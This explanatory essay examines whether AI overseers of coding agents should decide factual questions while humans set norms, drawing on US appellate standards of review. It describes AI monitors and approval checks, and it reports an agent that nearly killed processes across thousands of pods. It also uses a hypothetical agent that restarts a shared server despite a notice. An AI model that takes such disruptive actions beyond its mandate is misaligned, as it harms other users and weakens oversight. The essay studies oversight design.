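# Dividing oversight between AI and humans: facts for the machine, norms for people

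## The proposal and the argument for it

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks, rates or investigates the conduct or output of another AI system, or of people. Some of the most heavily used overseers watch coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer for a user. A coding agent can delete files, publish private data or shut down a machine that other people depend on, so its makers add a check before a proposed command runs. Until recently, that check was usually a person clicking "approve". In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved much of this checking to a second AI.

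The proposal is to limit such a handover to factual questions. AI overseers would decide questions like what an agent did and what it knew at the time, while humans would decide normative questions about what is required, permitted or acceptable. Appeal courts have long worked in a similar way. They mostly accept the trial court's account of what happened but decide for themselves what the law means.

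There seems to be no standard statement of the split for AI overseers. A security technologist, several legal scholars and some designers of AI safety systems have each published part of the proposal, so anyone who wants to judge it as a whole must first combine the parts.

### Why people cannot check everything

The argument for handing any oversight to AI starts from how badly people do when they must approve every step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt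 with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's AI overseer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the overseer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and paid testers have less at stake than engineers protecting a live system. Real users may well do better, but they would have to do more than six times better to close the gap.

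Another argument is the volume of actions to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old arrangement. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI monitors its own internal agents in a similar way. SecurityBrief reports that the monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, and people see only the interactions that look problematic.

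Neither company has adopted the split, though. OpenAI's reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of an action, and then approves or denies it. Its single verdict covers both a factual question, what the user intended, and a normative one, what the policy should forbid. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, find the same mixture in the usual account of human oversight, which includes spotting inaccurate outputs and failures as well as making normative judgments about justice and fairness. The split would assign the factual and normative work to different overseers.

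Dividing oversight this way would not reduce the number of actions to review. A person who had to judge whether each of the 720 actions was acceptable would again grow tired and click through them. So humans would have to set most norms in advance, as general rules, and judge only a few incidents case by case. One detail in Anthropic's data suggests that this might work. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting. People may look more carefully at large questions that come up rarely, although plans also differ from single commands in other ways.

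### Three questions about one restart

In an invented example, a coding agent works on a server that it shares with other people. It has instructions to "take reasonable care not to disrupt other users". It restarts the server, and forty people lose work.

Real agents have nearly done worse. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which its agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small bundles of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The AI overseer flagged the commands before they ran.

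Whether the agent read the notice that users were online is a question of fact. Such questions concern what happened, what exists or what someone intended, and an investigator answers them from evidence. An AI overseer can search the logs for when the notice appeared and compare that with the time of the restart. The question has a correct answer, though the overseer may get it wrong.

What reasonable care requires of an agent before it restarts a shared machine is a normative question, so searching the logs cannot settle it. The agent might only need to look for a notice, or it might need to warn everyone and wait ten minutes, or leave restarts to people altogether. The question is harder for a machine than for a human administrator, for a reason that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. "Reasonable care" is an open-textured duty, which means its wording leaves open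 what it demands in a given case. The law judges people under such duties by what it expects of other people, and judges have no equivalent group of peers for an AI. Where performance is measurable, as in reading medical scans, the paper suggests that regulators could start by requiring AI to match humans. It is hard to see what they would measure to decide whether an agent had taken reasonable care in restarting a server.

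Whether the restart fell short of reasonable care is a mixed question, because someone has to apply the standard to the established facts. It is also the question the forty people would ask. Courts have long struggled over who should answer mixed questions, and the formula "facts for the machine, norms for people" doesn't assign them to either. If the AI overseer answers, humans write the rule but have no part in applying it. If a person answers, that person has to understand the incident in some detail, which loses much of the labor savings.

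### Where published arguments draw the line

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives the plainest statement of the underlying idea in a short essay first published by IVY, *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). Schneier separates fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. Whether a tumor is cancerous is a fact-based question, and a patient should want the more accurate diagnostician, human or not. "What's the right thing to do here?" is a question for humans. Schneier expects fact-based work to follow the course of chess, where the best player was once a human, then a good human paired with a good computer, and is now a computer alone. Conflicts of values have no factual answer. When one person's right to play music conflicts with a neighbor's right to quiet, a society has to decide which matters more. Once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them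 and refer the hard cases back to people.

Applying a rule to a case means answering a mixed question, so Schneier's last suggestion in effect gives the machine the routine mixed questions as well as the factual ones. On this model, an AI overseer would decide for itself whether an ordinary restart was careless, and it would also decide which cases were hard enough to refer to a human.

In the comments under the essay, readers questioned the division between facts and norms. Colin noted that self-driving cars might demonstrably kill fewer people than human drivers do, and that a society could still find those deaths less acceptable, so the statistic alone does not decide the matter. Keith Douglas asked what justifies the division. People once thought grandmaster chess belonged to humans too, and if humans keep moral questions because they are better at them, what happens when someone builds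 a system that is better still?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, offers a more detailed division based on administrative law, the law that governs government agencies. The paper sorts agency decisions by how much judgment they involve. Some are high-volume decisions under fairly determinate criteria, such as whether an applicant's medical condition meets the statutory definition of disability. Caputo thinks AI suits these because the work consists of matching facts to legal categories. Technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards, involves more judgment. It mixes scientific evidence with policy judgment, and AI can at most make the experts' work easier to audit. Trade-offs such as drug safety against patient access involve the most judgment and need a democratic legitimacy that no technical system can supply. An AI that claimed to resolve them would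 risk "values laundering", hiding a choice between values behind an appearance of neutrality. It should instead set out the options and show who wins and who loses under each.

So Caputo, like Schneier, would let the machine decide many mixed questions, provided the criteria are clear. "Reasonable care" is far from a clear criterion, so the server case would probably not qualify.

A different argument comes from legal scholarship on AI in the courts. The usual compromise there is to let AI assist while a human judge stays in charge, and the objection is that this can turn out worse than openly delegating the work to AI. People who watch a machine do a task become less vigilant, eventually lose the skill, and begin to sign whatever the machine produces. Meanwhile, their presence reassures everyone, so courts may accept tools that they would never trust to work alone. The proposed remedy is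 for a court to break judging into smaller tasks, giving some wholly to AI once it has tested the tool and leaving the others wholly to the judge. Where their contributions are too interwoven to separate, the court should choose either the judge or the AI, even if that means keeping AI out.

This argument supports a clean division of work between AI and humans better than it supports giving fact-finding to AI. The paper would hand over tasks such as transcribing hearings and managing files. It expresses skepticism about using AI to establish the facts of a case, on the grounds that this requires an understanding of language and people that AI lacks. Someone who accepts the argument for clean boundaries therefore still needs separate evidence that AI should do the fact-finding.

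### The five premises

Put together, these pieces yield an argument with five premises:

1. Factual and normative questions can be separated.
2. AI finds facts at least as well as people do.
3. Normative questions belong to humans.
4. A reviewer can catch wrong findings.
5. Whoever decides the norms controls the outcome.

If all five hold, the split provides the speed and accuracy of AI investigators while people stay in control. Each has some initial plausibility, and the following sections test them against court doctrine, philosophy and experiments.

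Engineers have already tried to design systems around the separation in premise 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that acts as a guardrail for other systems. It estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if that probability crosses a set threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalizes the idea with two limits on how much the system may raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that harm occurs and the chance that it does not). One limit, α, applies to each output, and designers set it low enough to allow for errors in the estimate. The other, A_safe, caps the added risk of the whole deployment. The paper calls this cap "normatively specified", which means that people decide how much risk to accept and leave the estimate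 to the machine.

Setting the threshold is not the only normative decision in this arrangement, because someone must first define the harmful event. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a policy, which is a question of both fact and norms. In the restarted-server example, the estimate would depend on what counts as disrupting a user.

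Premise 2, on the accuracy of AI fact-finders, can be tested. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, described giving an AI and several experienced judges the same recorded testimony and documents, in cases where the organizers already know the truth, and counting who gets it right more often. For written opinions that apply the law, Volokh proposed testing whether the AI's opinion persuades a panel of evaluators, since observers disagree about which legal answers are correct. Much of the appeal of dividing oversight between AI and humans is that factual findings, unlike legal opinions, can be scored against a known answer. Volokh did not conclude that AI should be limited to fact-finding, however, and went on to consider using AI systems as judges.

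The strongest support for premise 3, which reserves normative questions for humans, also answers Keith Douglas. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) grants that an AI might understand human values perfectly but denies that it should choose a society's research questions. On this account, a community works out its values by deliberating rather than discovering them as fixed facts, and a correct answer from a machine would bypass that deliberation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise reserves the authority to set and revise standards for people or institutions, but allows them to delegate execution, verification and routine decisions. Both papers base the human role on authority rather than skill, so better AI would not undermine it. It is less obvious that an argument about research agendas carries over to a rule about server restarts.

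Premise 4, that a reviewer can catch wrong findings, seems to conflict with the reason for proposing the split. If people missed 86% of the dangerous commands put in front of them, they may also miss a false sentence in an AI overseer's report. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The hopeful reply is that a reviewer need not redo the work. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points to courts that supervise agencies far more expert than themselves. The courts demand reasons and check that the agency considered the whole record, the body of evidence behind its decision, even when they cannot tell whether the decision was correct.

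Premise 5 is that control over the norms is control over the outcome, but the outcome depends just as much on the facts. Suppose people decide that reasonable care means never restarting a server while anyone is logged in. The verdict on the agent then depends on both their rule and the finding about who was logged in. An overseer that wrongly reported that no one was logged in would clear the agent without changing the rule.

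## Standards of review and why courts defer on facts

Suppose the forty people who lost work dispute the AI overseer's report on the restart. A human reviewer must then decide how far to trust the report. Appeal courts face the same problem when someone challenges a trial court's findings, and they have rules for it. A standard of review sets how wrong a decision must look before a reviewer may overturn it. Deference means letting a decision stand even though the reviewer might have preferred a different one. The reviewer normally works only from the record and hears no new evidence.

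### The four American standards

Under de novo review, the reviewer decides the question as if nobody had answered it before. American appeal courts review questions of law this way. Oldfather (2009) points out in *Universal De Novo Review* that introductory textbooks disagree about the reason. Some imply that appeal judges are more competent at law, although trial judges have similar training. Others cite uniformity, since a statute should mean the same thing in every courtroom.

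Appeal courts review a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error. Under Rule 52(a)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), these findings "must not be set aside unless clearly erroneous". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985) is the leading explanation of that phrase. It allows an appeal court to reverse only if the whole of the evidence leaves the court with a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. If the trial judge's account is plausible in light of the full record, the finding stands, even when the appeal judges would have weighed the evidence differently.

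Substantial-evidence review applies to facts that a government agency finds after a formal hearing. The court upholds the finding if a reasonable person could have reached it on the evidence. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on questions of law. According to Miller's *To Defer or Not to Defer*, the same opinion described the standard for agency facts as deferential. Some scholars consider even this deference unconstitutional, because the Constitution assigns judging to courts. Miller thinks it is lawful at least in cases about public rights, such as government benefits.

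In the server example, suppose the overseer found that the agent had not read the notice about other users. According to the log, the notice reached the agent's terminal forty seconds before the restart, at the end of a long block of output. The software around the agent sometimes cuts long output short before the model receives it, and the log does not record whether that happened here. A human reviewing this evidence thinks the agent probably did see the notice.

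If the agent's written reasoning also included the line "a short interruption should be fine", the reviewer would be firmly convinced that the agent knew about the other users, though a reasonable person could still take the remark to refer to the agent's own background jobs. If the agent had copied the notice word for word into its reasoning, no reasonable person could accept the overseer's finding.

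| Evidence against the finding | De novo | Clear error | Substantial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice reached the terminal | Overturn | Uphold | Uphold |
| The agent also wrote of "a short interruption" | Overturn | Overturn | Uphold |
| The agent also copied out the notice | Overturn | Overturn | Overturn |

In the top row, the reviewer has found a probable mistake, but both deferential standards require the reviewer to let the finding stand. This raises a difficulty for premise 4, the claim that a reviewer can catch wrong findings.

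Abuse-of-discretion review covers choices that a judge makes while handling a case, such as whether to accept a late filing. The reviewer overturns a choice only if it fell outside the range of reasonable ones. For example, the overseer might have decided that six hours was too long to spend recovering a backup log that would have shown exactly what text the model received. A reviewer who would have recovered the log must still accept that decision if a sensible investigator could have made it, even though the finding then rests on less evidence. If the decision was indefensible, the reviewer can send the matter back for another look.

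This standard assumes that someone weighed the options. Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* suggests that a judge working from an AI's analysis may not always do this. A summary can be accurate and still make one permissible outcome look inevitable, an effect the article calls "discretion flattening". An appeal court would then defer to the outcome even though nobody had weighed the alternatives.

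### The case of the recreation director

According to the opinion on FindLaw, the dispute in *Anderson* began in 1975, when Bessemer City, North Carolina, set out to hire a recreation director. The only woman among the eight applicants, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, lost to a 24-year-old man with a recent degree in physical education. The four men on the hiring committee voted for him and the one woman voted for her. After a two-day trial, a judge found that the schoolteacher was better qualified, that the committee had seriously asked only her how her spouse felt about the job, and that the men were biased. A federal appeals court rejected all three findings, and the Supreme Court restored them.

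Much of the argument concerned one remark. Auddie Boone, the woman on the committee, testified that she had made a "comment" to the successful candidate about how his new bride would react. The appeal judges read the transcript and concluded that men had faced the same question. The trial judge, who heard her testify, took the remark as a joke. The Supreme Court thought nobody could tell from the transcript which reading was correct, though Boone's tone of voice might have made it clear.

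The trial judge and the appeal judges worked from largely undisputed evidence about the candidates' backgrounds, and tone of voice had no bearing on who was better qualified. They disagreed about what the job involved. The trial judge thought it meant running a broad recreation program for the whole city, while the appeal judges thought it was mainly about athletics. The Supreme Court found both views plausible, so it kept the trial judge's.

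It had three other reasons for deferring, which apply to documents as well as to witnesses. Trial judges spend much of their time finding facts and become skilled at it. Having appeal judges repeat the work would use a lot of court resources and add very little accuracy. And the parties have already worked to persuade one judge and should not have to persuade three more.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but declined to endorse deference on findings that rest wholly on documents. Some appeal courts had long rejected such deference, and this case did not require the Court to settle the question. Justice Powell worried that overburdened appeal courts would take the ruling as permission to skim the record. He saw nothing wrong with the appeal judges having read all of it. On his view, deference restricts when a reviewer may reverse, but the reviewer can still read as closely as before.

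The majority did not claim to know what had happened in Bessemer City. It observed that even a trial judge often cannot be confident of what happened. So the fact that a finding survived review is fairly weak evidence that it is true.

### Do the reasons carry over to an AI fact-finder?

The argument for deferring to whoever saw the witnesses mostly fails for an AI overseer. An overseer investigating a coding agent reads logs, code and messages, and its reviewer can open the same files. Even if the overseer questions the agent, the exchange is text, and a transcript preserves all of it. Justice Blackmun hesitated to defer in this kind of case. The overseer's advantage is that it may have read two hundred thousand lines of logs that the reviewer has no time to read.

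The argument from practice is stronger for an AI overseer, because its skill can be tested rather than presumed. Courts seldom learn whether a trial judge's findings were true, whereas developers can score an overseer on staged incidents, much as Volokh proposed. A good score might justify more deference than a judge's experience does, and a poor one would justify less. But a score applies only to the model and type of question tested. An overseer that reliably reconstructs the order of commands may be bad at inferring what another model knew, and an update to the overseer could change both results.

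It is also difficult to agree on how to measure accuracy when the questions are less clear-cut. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) discusses AI judges in general and finds them hard to compare with human judges even on bail, where researchers can track what released defendants do. Hasday suggests scoring an AI by how well it matches the decisions of human appeal judges. That would be a poor measure for findings of fact, because appeal judges who apply clear-error review decide only whether the trial judge's account is acceptable, not what happened.

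Of the arguments for deferring on facts, AI most changes the one about the time and effort of repeating an investigation, which are now small for a machine but still large for a person. Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of an experiment by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio. Rodriguez had presided over a seven-week trial about Texas election law, with more than 70 witnesses and hundreds of thousands of exhibits. The 140-page opinion took ten months. Afterwards, out of curiosity, he ran the same evidence through an AI tool, which drafted within minutes findings of fact that had taken his team weeks. The draft needed some fact-checking, and one judge's recollection doesn't establish how accurate the tool was.

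A reviewer could order a second investigation from a different model at little expense, and use human time only where the two reports conflict. The Supreme Court did not have this option to consider in 1985. How much accuracy a second report adds depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, and models trained on similar text may well do so. The old argument for deference still holds for human reviewers. Miller estimates that it would take about 6,500 Supreme Courts to handle the caseload of the Social Security Administration, which hears over 650,000 cases a year. Miller admits the comparison is rough, but AI overseers already produce far more decisions than that.

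Most AI oversight has no counterpart to the parties' effort. The forty users did not know about the investigation, and nobody spoke for the agent. An overseer cannot claim deference on this ground unless affected people get a chance to contest its findings.

Courts review questions of law de novo partly because a misread statute can affect many cases, and that reason may start to apply to facts. Trial judges err in different directions, so a mistaken finding usually harms only the parties to one case. But a single overseer model may investigate millions of incidents, and if it tends to assume that agents overlook notices, it will repeat that error throughout. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* makes a related point about government agencies' software, whose design influences both how officials decide cases and what enters the record that courts later read.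 A reviewer looking at one finding at a time could easily miss a repeated error, so someone would have to audit the overseer's findings across many incidents.

### Schlegel's case for starting afresh

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Scott Schlegel, a judge on a Louisiana state appeal court, sees a strong argument for giving AI-assisted findings no deference. Schlegel would consider extending de novo review to everything that AI helped a trial court decide, including facts, rulings on evidence and the amount of damages.

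The argument against deferring to AI is that an appeal court can test a human judge's explanation of how the evidence led to the result, but an AI system's workings are obscure even to its makers. Its training data may contain historical biases, and the appeal court normally cannot inspect that data. The trial court's usual advantages, such as watching the witnesses, also count for less if a machine weighed the evidence. Schlegel asks, "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" Daily Journal's *The invisible co-judge* raises the same concern about how appeal courts can review decisions influenced by systems that cannot explain their outputs.

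Schlegel concedes that de novo review would probably increase appeal courts' workload and could slow the whole process. The standard should also be flexible, in case AI systems become easier to explain.

Juries usually give no reasons either, and American courts defer to them heavily, so opacity by itself has never ruled out deference. But juries come with safeguards. Both sides help select the jurors, the jurors must deliberate together, and the Constitution guarantees a jury in many cases. Anyone who wants similar deference for an AI overseer has to name a substitute for these safeguards, most likely a measured record of accuracy.

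The term "AI-assisted" also covers too much. A judge might use AI to locate an exhibit or might let it decide which witness to believe, and only the latter seems to call for a fresh look at the facts. Judge Schlegel has since warned that a court may sanction a lawyer who makes a mistake with AI, but a judge's mistake "could become precedent" (Smith and Sanders, 2026, *AI in the Judiciary*). That is a good reason for care with AI-written law, but it has less force for findings of fact, which do not normally bind later courts.

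The main problem with dividing oversight this way is the workload. If humans decided every factual question afresh, the AI overseer would be no more than a research assistant. Humans would have less work if they reopened only disputed findings, as appeal courts do, but that relies on somebody noticing the error and complaining. The losing side in litigation has a strong reason to complain, whereas someone whose work was lost in a restart may never learn that a report exists.

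*Anderson* takes a middle course on findings that someone else drafted. The trial judge announced the result in a short memorandum, then asked the winning side's lawyer to write detailed findings. The appeal court thought this justified closer scrutiny. The Supreme Court had itself criticized judges who copied a winner's draft word for word, but it applied ordinary clear-error review here because it saw the findings as the judge's "own considered conclusions". The judge had supplied the framework, the losing city had responded to the draft at length, and the final findings differed considerably from it.

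A judge who treated an AI's draft the same way would have a good claim to ordinary deference. That claim isn't available under the split, because the AI is meant to find the facts so that no human needs to, which leaves no human's considered conclusions to defer to.

### Leis and the problem of agency reasons

Agencies may face this problem on a larger scale than courts because they decide so many cases. In *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, Leis (2023) considers what a court should do when an agency relies on AI to find facts in a formal hearing. Congress did not anticipate this when it passed the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies act and how courts review them. Courts can examine the reasoning of an administrative law judge, the official who ordinarily hears such cases, but they cannot examine an AI's reasoning in the same way. Leis expects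 a court will have to rule on the matter before Congress rewrites the Act, and therefore seeks a standard for AI fact-finding that fits both the existing statute and a century of case law.

That constraint prevents a court from simply adopting Schlegel's answer, since the Act already prescribes substantial-evidence review for facts found in formal hearings. It also exposes a tension between checking whether the evidence supports a finding and checking whether the agency reasoned properly. A court can do the first by looking at the evidence, however the AI arrived at its conclusion. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the duty to reason properly as a requirement that agencies show their work.

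An AI can always supply an explanation, but according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), nothing guarantees that the reason a model gives is the one it actually used. A court might therefore approve a sensible explanation unrelated to how the model reached the finding.

Defenders of opaque findings can point to *Biestek v. Berryhill*, a Supreme Court case that *Administrative adjudication* describes. An expert on jobs testified at a disability hearing, and the hearing judge would not make her produce the data behind her testimony. Biestek, who lost the claim, wanted a rule that such testimony could never count as substantial evidence. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected any such categorical rule. By analogy, an AI's finding would not automatically fail just because nobody could see how the model reached it. The analogy is imperfect because the hearing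 judge could have ordered the expert to hand over her data, but no order can produce reasoning that a model's developers do not know how to extract.

### What courts have done so far

When AI errors turned up in court orders in 2025 and 2026, appeal courts mostly responded with criticism or unusual remedies rather than a new standard of review. In the most dramatic ruling, on October 22, 2026, the federal Fifth Circuit reassigned a Mississippi case. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes the July 2025 order in which Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public education. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three institutions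 had already canceled programs because of the law. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, which reached the public docket by mistake.

The appeal court vacated a later injunction in the case and ordered the whole case reassigned to another judge, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges had asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That question goes beyond the accuracy of any single finding, because once a reviewer knows that a fact-finder invented some things, the rest of its work looks less trustworthy too.

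The state's lawyers, not the appeal judges, first caught these errors, within two days. They knew who the parties were and had a strong motive to object. The trial court removed the faulty order from the docket and replaced it, but the state had kept a copy and attached it to a later filing. Premise 4 looks much more plausible when a well-informed opponent reads every finding, but few of the AI overseers now checking coding agents have such an opponent.

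State appeal courts have been milder. In a California dispute over a dog, ArcaMax reports, the trial court's order contained invented cases. The appeal court criticized the order but let it stand, noting that the trial judge could have reached the same result without the invented cases. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports that a Georgia appeal court used the word "regrettable" about an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted and the trial judge had signed. Mixon, in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, wants a harsher rule, under which an order that rests on fabricated legal authority would automatically be overturned, even if the fabrication did not affect the outcome.

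Mixon's rule would be easy to apply, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. It would help little with the overseer's report on the server, because the overseer might cite only genuine log entries and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Deference could even protect such an error. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a warning that a lazy official could rubber-stamp an AI's ruling and a court could not then overturn it. The official assumes that the AI has checked the evidence, and the court assumes that the official has. Both assumptions may seem reasonable even though no human has looked at the facts.

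Quebec's courts have tried to prevent this with rules that are almost the opposite of the split. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) summarizes their 2026 guidelines, which allow judges to use AI to polish text they have already written or to find information in a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to analyze facts, assess evidence and credibility, or carry out legal reasoning, so the guidelines treat fact-finding as no more suitable for a machine than law.

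American judges have at least shown unease. In February 2026, another Fifth Circuit panel commented in a footnote on Judge Rodriguez's newspaper interview. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the panel was not certain the interview concerned the case before it but warned against any public perception that judges outsource their judgment to AI. Zeller objects that Rodriguez had finished the opinion before trying the tool.

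### Earning deference

Whether the agent read the notice is a question of fact, but that alone doesn't establish how far a reviewer should trust the overseer's answer. The trial judge in *Anderson* received deference because of the judge's position, skill and procedure, and an overseer has to supply its own reasons. Some of its findings need very little trust because the reviewer can quickly check them. For example, if the overseer finds that the notice reached the terminal forty seconds before the restart, it can point the reviewer to the log entry.

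The overseer's finding that "the agent did not read it" is an inference about another model, and the log entry does not prove it. A reviewer would have reason to defer if the overseer had a good record on similar inferences in staged incidents, and more reason if the affected users had been able to challenge the finding. Without either, a reviewer who thinks the finding is probably wrong has little reason to uphold it.

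## Mixed questions of law and fact

Suppose the human reviewer and the AI overseer agree about everything that happened on the server. The agent read the notice that other people were online and restarted the machine forty seconds later. They may still disagree about whether the agent took reasonable care. Even a general ruling on what "reasonable care" means won't quite settle that, because someone still has to decide whether the restart met that standard.

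### Three steps in one decision

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), Justice Elena Kagan separated such a decision into three steps. A judge must choose a legal test, find the historical facts (in Kagan's words, "who did what, when or where, how or why"), and decide whether those facts meet the test. The third step is the mixed question. The choice of test affects which facts matter. If reasonable care only requires an agent to look for a notice, nobody needs to find out how long it waited afterwards.

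American appeal courts decide for themselves which legal test applies, and they defer heavily to the fact-finder on the historical facts. They have no settled rule for who applies the test to those facts, because the fact-finder and the reviewer both have a good claim to do it. Whoever has read the whole log is well placed to judge whether the restart was careless, since that depends on what one agent did on one morning. But the judgment is also about what care requires, and the makers of other agents will want to know that before their own systems restart anything. Over the past four decades, the Supreme Court has sometimes left this step to the fact-finder and sometimes had appeal courts decide it afresh.

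### Motive at a railway-car factory

In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Black employees at a railway-car factory in Bessemer, Alabama, challenged the company's seniority system. Workers built up seniority within one department and usually lost it if they moved to another. Before 1965 the company had openly discriminated by race when it assigned jobs, so a worker might have to give up years of seniority to leave a department the company had chosen on racial grounds. Federal civil rights law nevertheless protected a seniority system with unequal effects unless the differences came from an intention to discriminate, and the trial judge found no such intention.

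The federal appeal court disagreed. It treated intent as an "ultimate fact", meaning one that decides the case, and claimed the power to judge it independently. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White wrote that whether the system's negotiators meant to discriminate was a "pure question of fact", and that the rule protecting trial judges' findings makes no exception for findings that decide the case.

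White distinguished this from a mixed question. He left open how appeals courts should review mixed questions, an issue that had split the lower courts. He admitted that the Court knew of no principle that would "unerringly distinguish a factual finding from a legal conclusion".

The question was purely factual because Congress had defined the wrong as requiring an actual motive. If the statute had let judges presume a bad intention from unequal effects, someone would have had to decide how unequal the effects must be, and the question would not have been purely factual.

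This makes intent a less reliable example of a factual question when an overseer is investigating an AI agent. People know roughly what it means for a union negotiator to have a motive, even if they can't prove it. For a coding agent, someone must first decide what counts as evidence of intent and what counts as intent itself. Candidates might include a line in the agent's written reasoning, or the way the agent behaves when investigators rerun the task without the notice. Until people decide, an overseer that reports on an agent's intentions is also deciding what counts as an intention.

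The Supreme Court also objected to the appeal judges finding missing facts themselves. The appeal judges thought the trial judge had wrongly ignored the racial motives of a second union at the plant. They could correct that as a legal error, but the Court said they should then have sent the case back, even though it had already gone through three trials since 1971. If AI oversight worked the same way, a human who corrected the overseer's standard would normally return the incident to the overseer to apply the corrected standard.

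### A confession, and who is better placed to judge it

In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the courts that had found the facts should not have the final decision on a mixed question. In 1973, New Jersey police questioned a man for 58 minutes about the murder of a 17-year-old girl. The detective falsely told him that a witness had identified him at the victim's home and that police had found blood on his front stoop. The detective also suggested that the killer had a mental problem and needed help, not punishment. The man confessed, then fell into what the detective called a "state of shock", and an ambulance took him to the hospital.

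The trial judge admitted the confession. A state appeal court ruled it inadmissible as the product of "mind-bending psychological compulsion", but the state supreme court reversed that ruling, with three justices dissenting. A federal appeal court then treated voluntariness as a question of fact, so federal law required it to presume that the state court was right.

Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that federal judges should defer on questions such as how long the interrogation lasted and what the police did, but said they had to decide for themselves whether the police had obtained the confession constitutionally. That depends as much on which police methods are compatible with a system that presumes innocence as on whether the suspect's will gave way.

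O'Connor wrote that calling something a question of law, a question of fact or a mixed question is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". When Congress has given no instruction and the issue falls between a pure legal standard and a simple fact, the Court has at times asked which judge is better positioned to decide it. The Court treats juror bias as factual, even though the Constitution guarantees an impartial jury, because the trial judge watches the juror answer questions. By contrast, once judges know what happened in an interrogation room, having watched the witnesses gives the trial judge little advantage in deciding whether the confession was voluntary.

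O'Connor's claim applies only to some cases, so it is weaker than the theory that the distinction is only a label. Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, found even this claim hard to follow, because he saw no sensible difference between voluntariness and issues that the Court already treated as factual, such as whether a defendant is competent to stand trial.

O'Connor gave another reason for a second review. Police interrogate suspects in private, and judges are understandably reluctant to exclude a confession that seems reliable, so a court is more likely to get the question wrong. An AI overseer might have a similar weakness if the company that built it also sells the agent under investigation.

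### Why judges look harder when constitutional rights are at stake

Two years after *Pullman-Standard*, the Supreme Court treated a finding about state of mind differently. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker maker sued over a magazine review that said the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". Under the First Amendment, Bose had to show that the magazine knew this was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The trial judge disbelieved the reviewer's explanation and found that he knew the statement was false. The Supreme Court held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves such knowledge or recklessness.

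What a reviewer knew seems as much a question of fact as what a union negotiator wanted. In *Miller v. Fenton*, Justice O'Connor explained that some legal principles get their meaning only when judges apply them to particular circumstances. If appeal judges had to presume that every trial court's conclusion was right, they would lose control over what those principles mean, including the ones that set the limits of free speech.

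*Ornelas v. United States* (1996) took a similar approach to police searches. Officers in Milwaukee had found cocaine behind a panel in a car, and the defendants argued that the officers had lacked sufficient grounds to stop and search. The Court told appeal judges to review the historical facts for clear error and give due weight to the inferences of local judges and officers. The appeal judges then had to decide for themselves whether the facts amounted to probable cause, the level of suspicion that justifies a search.

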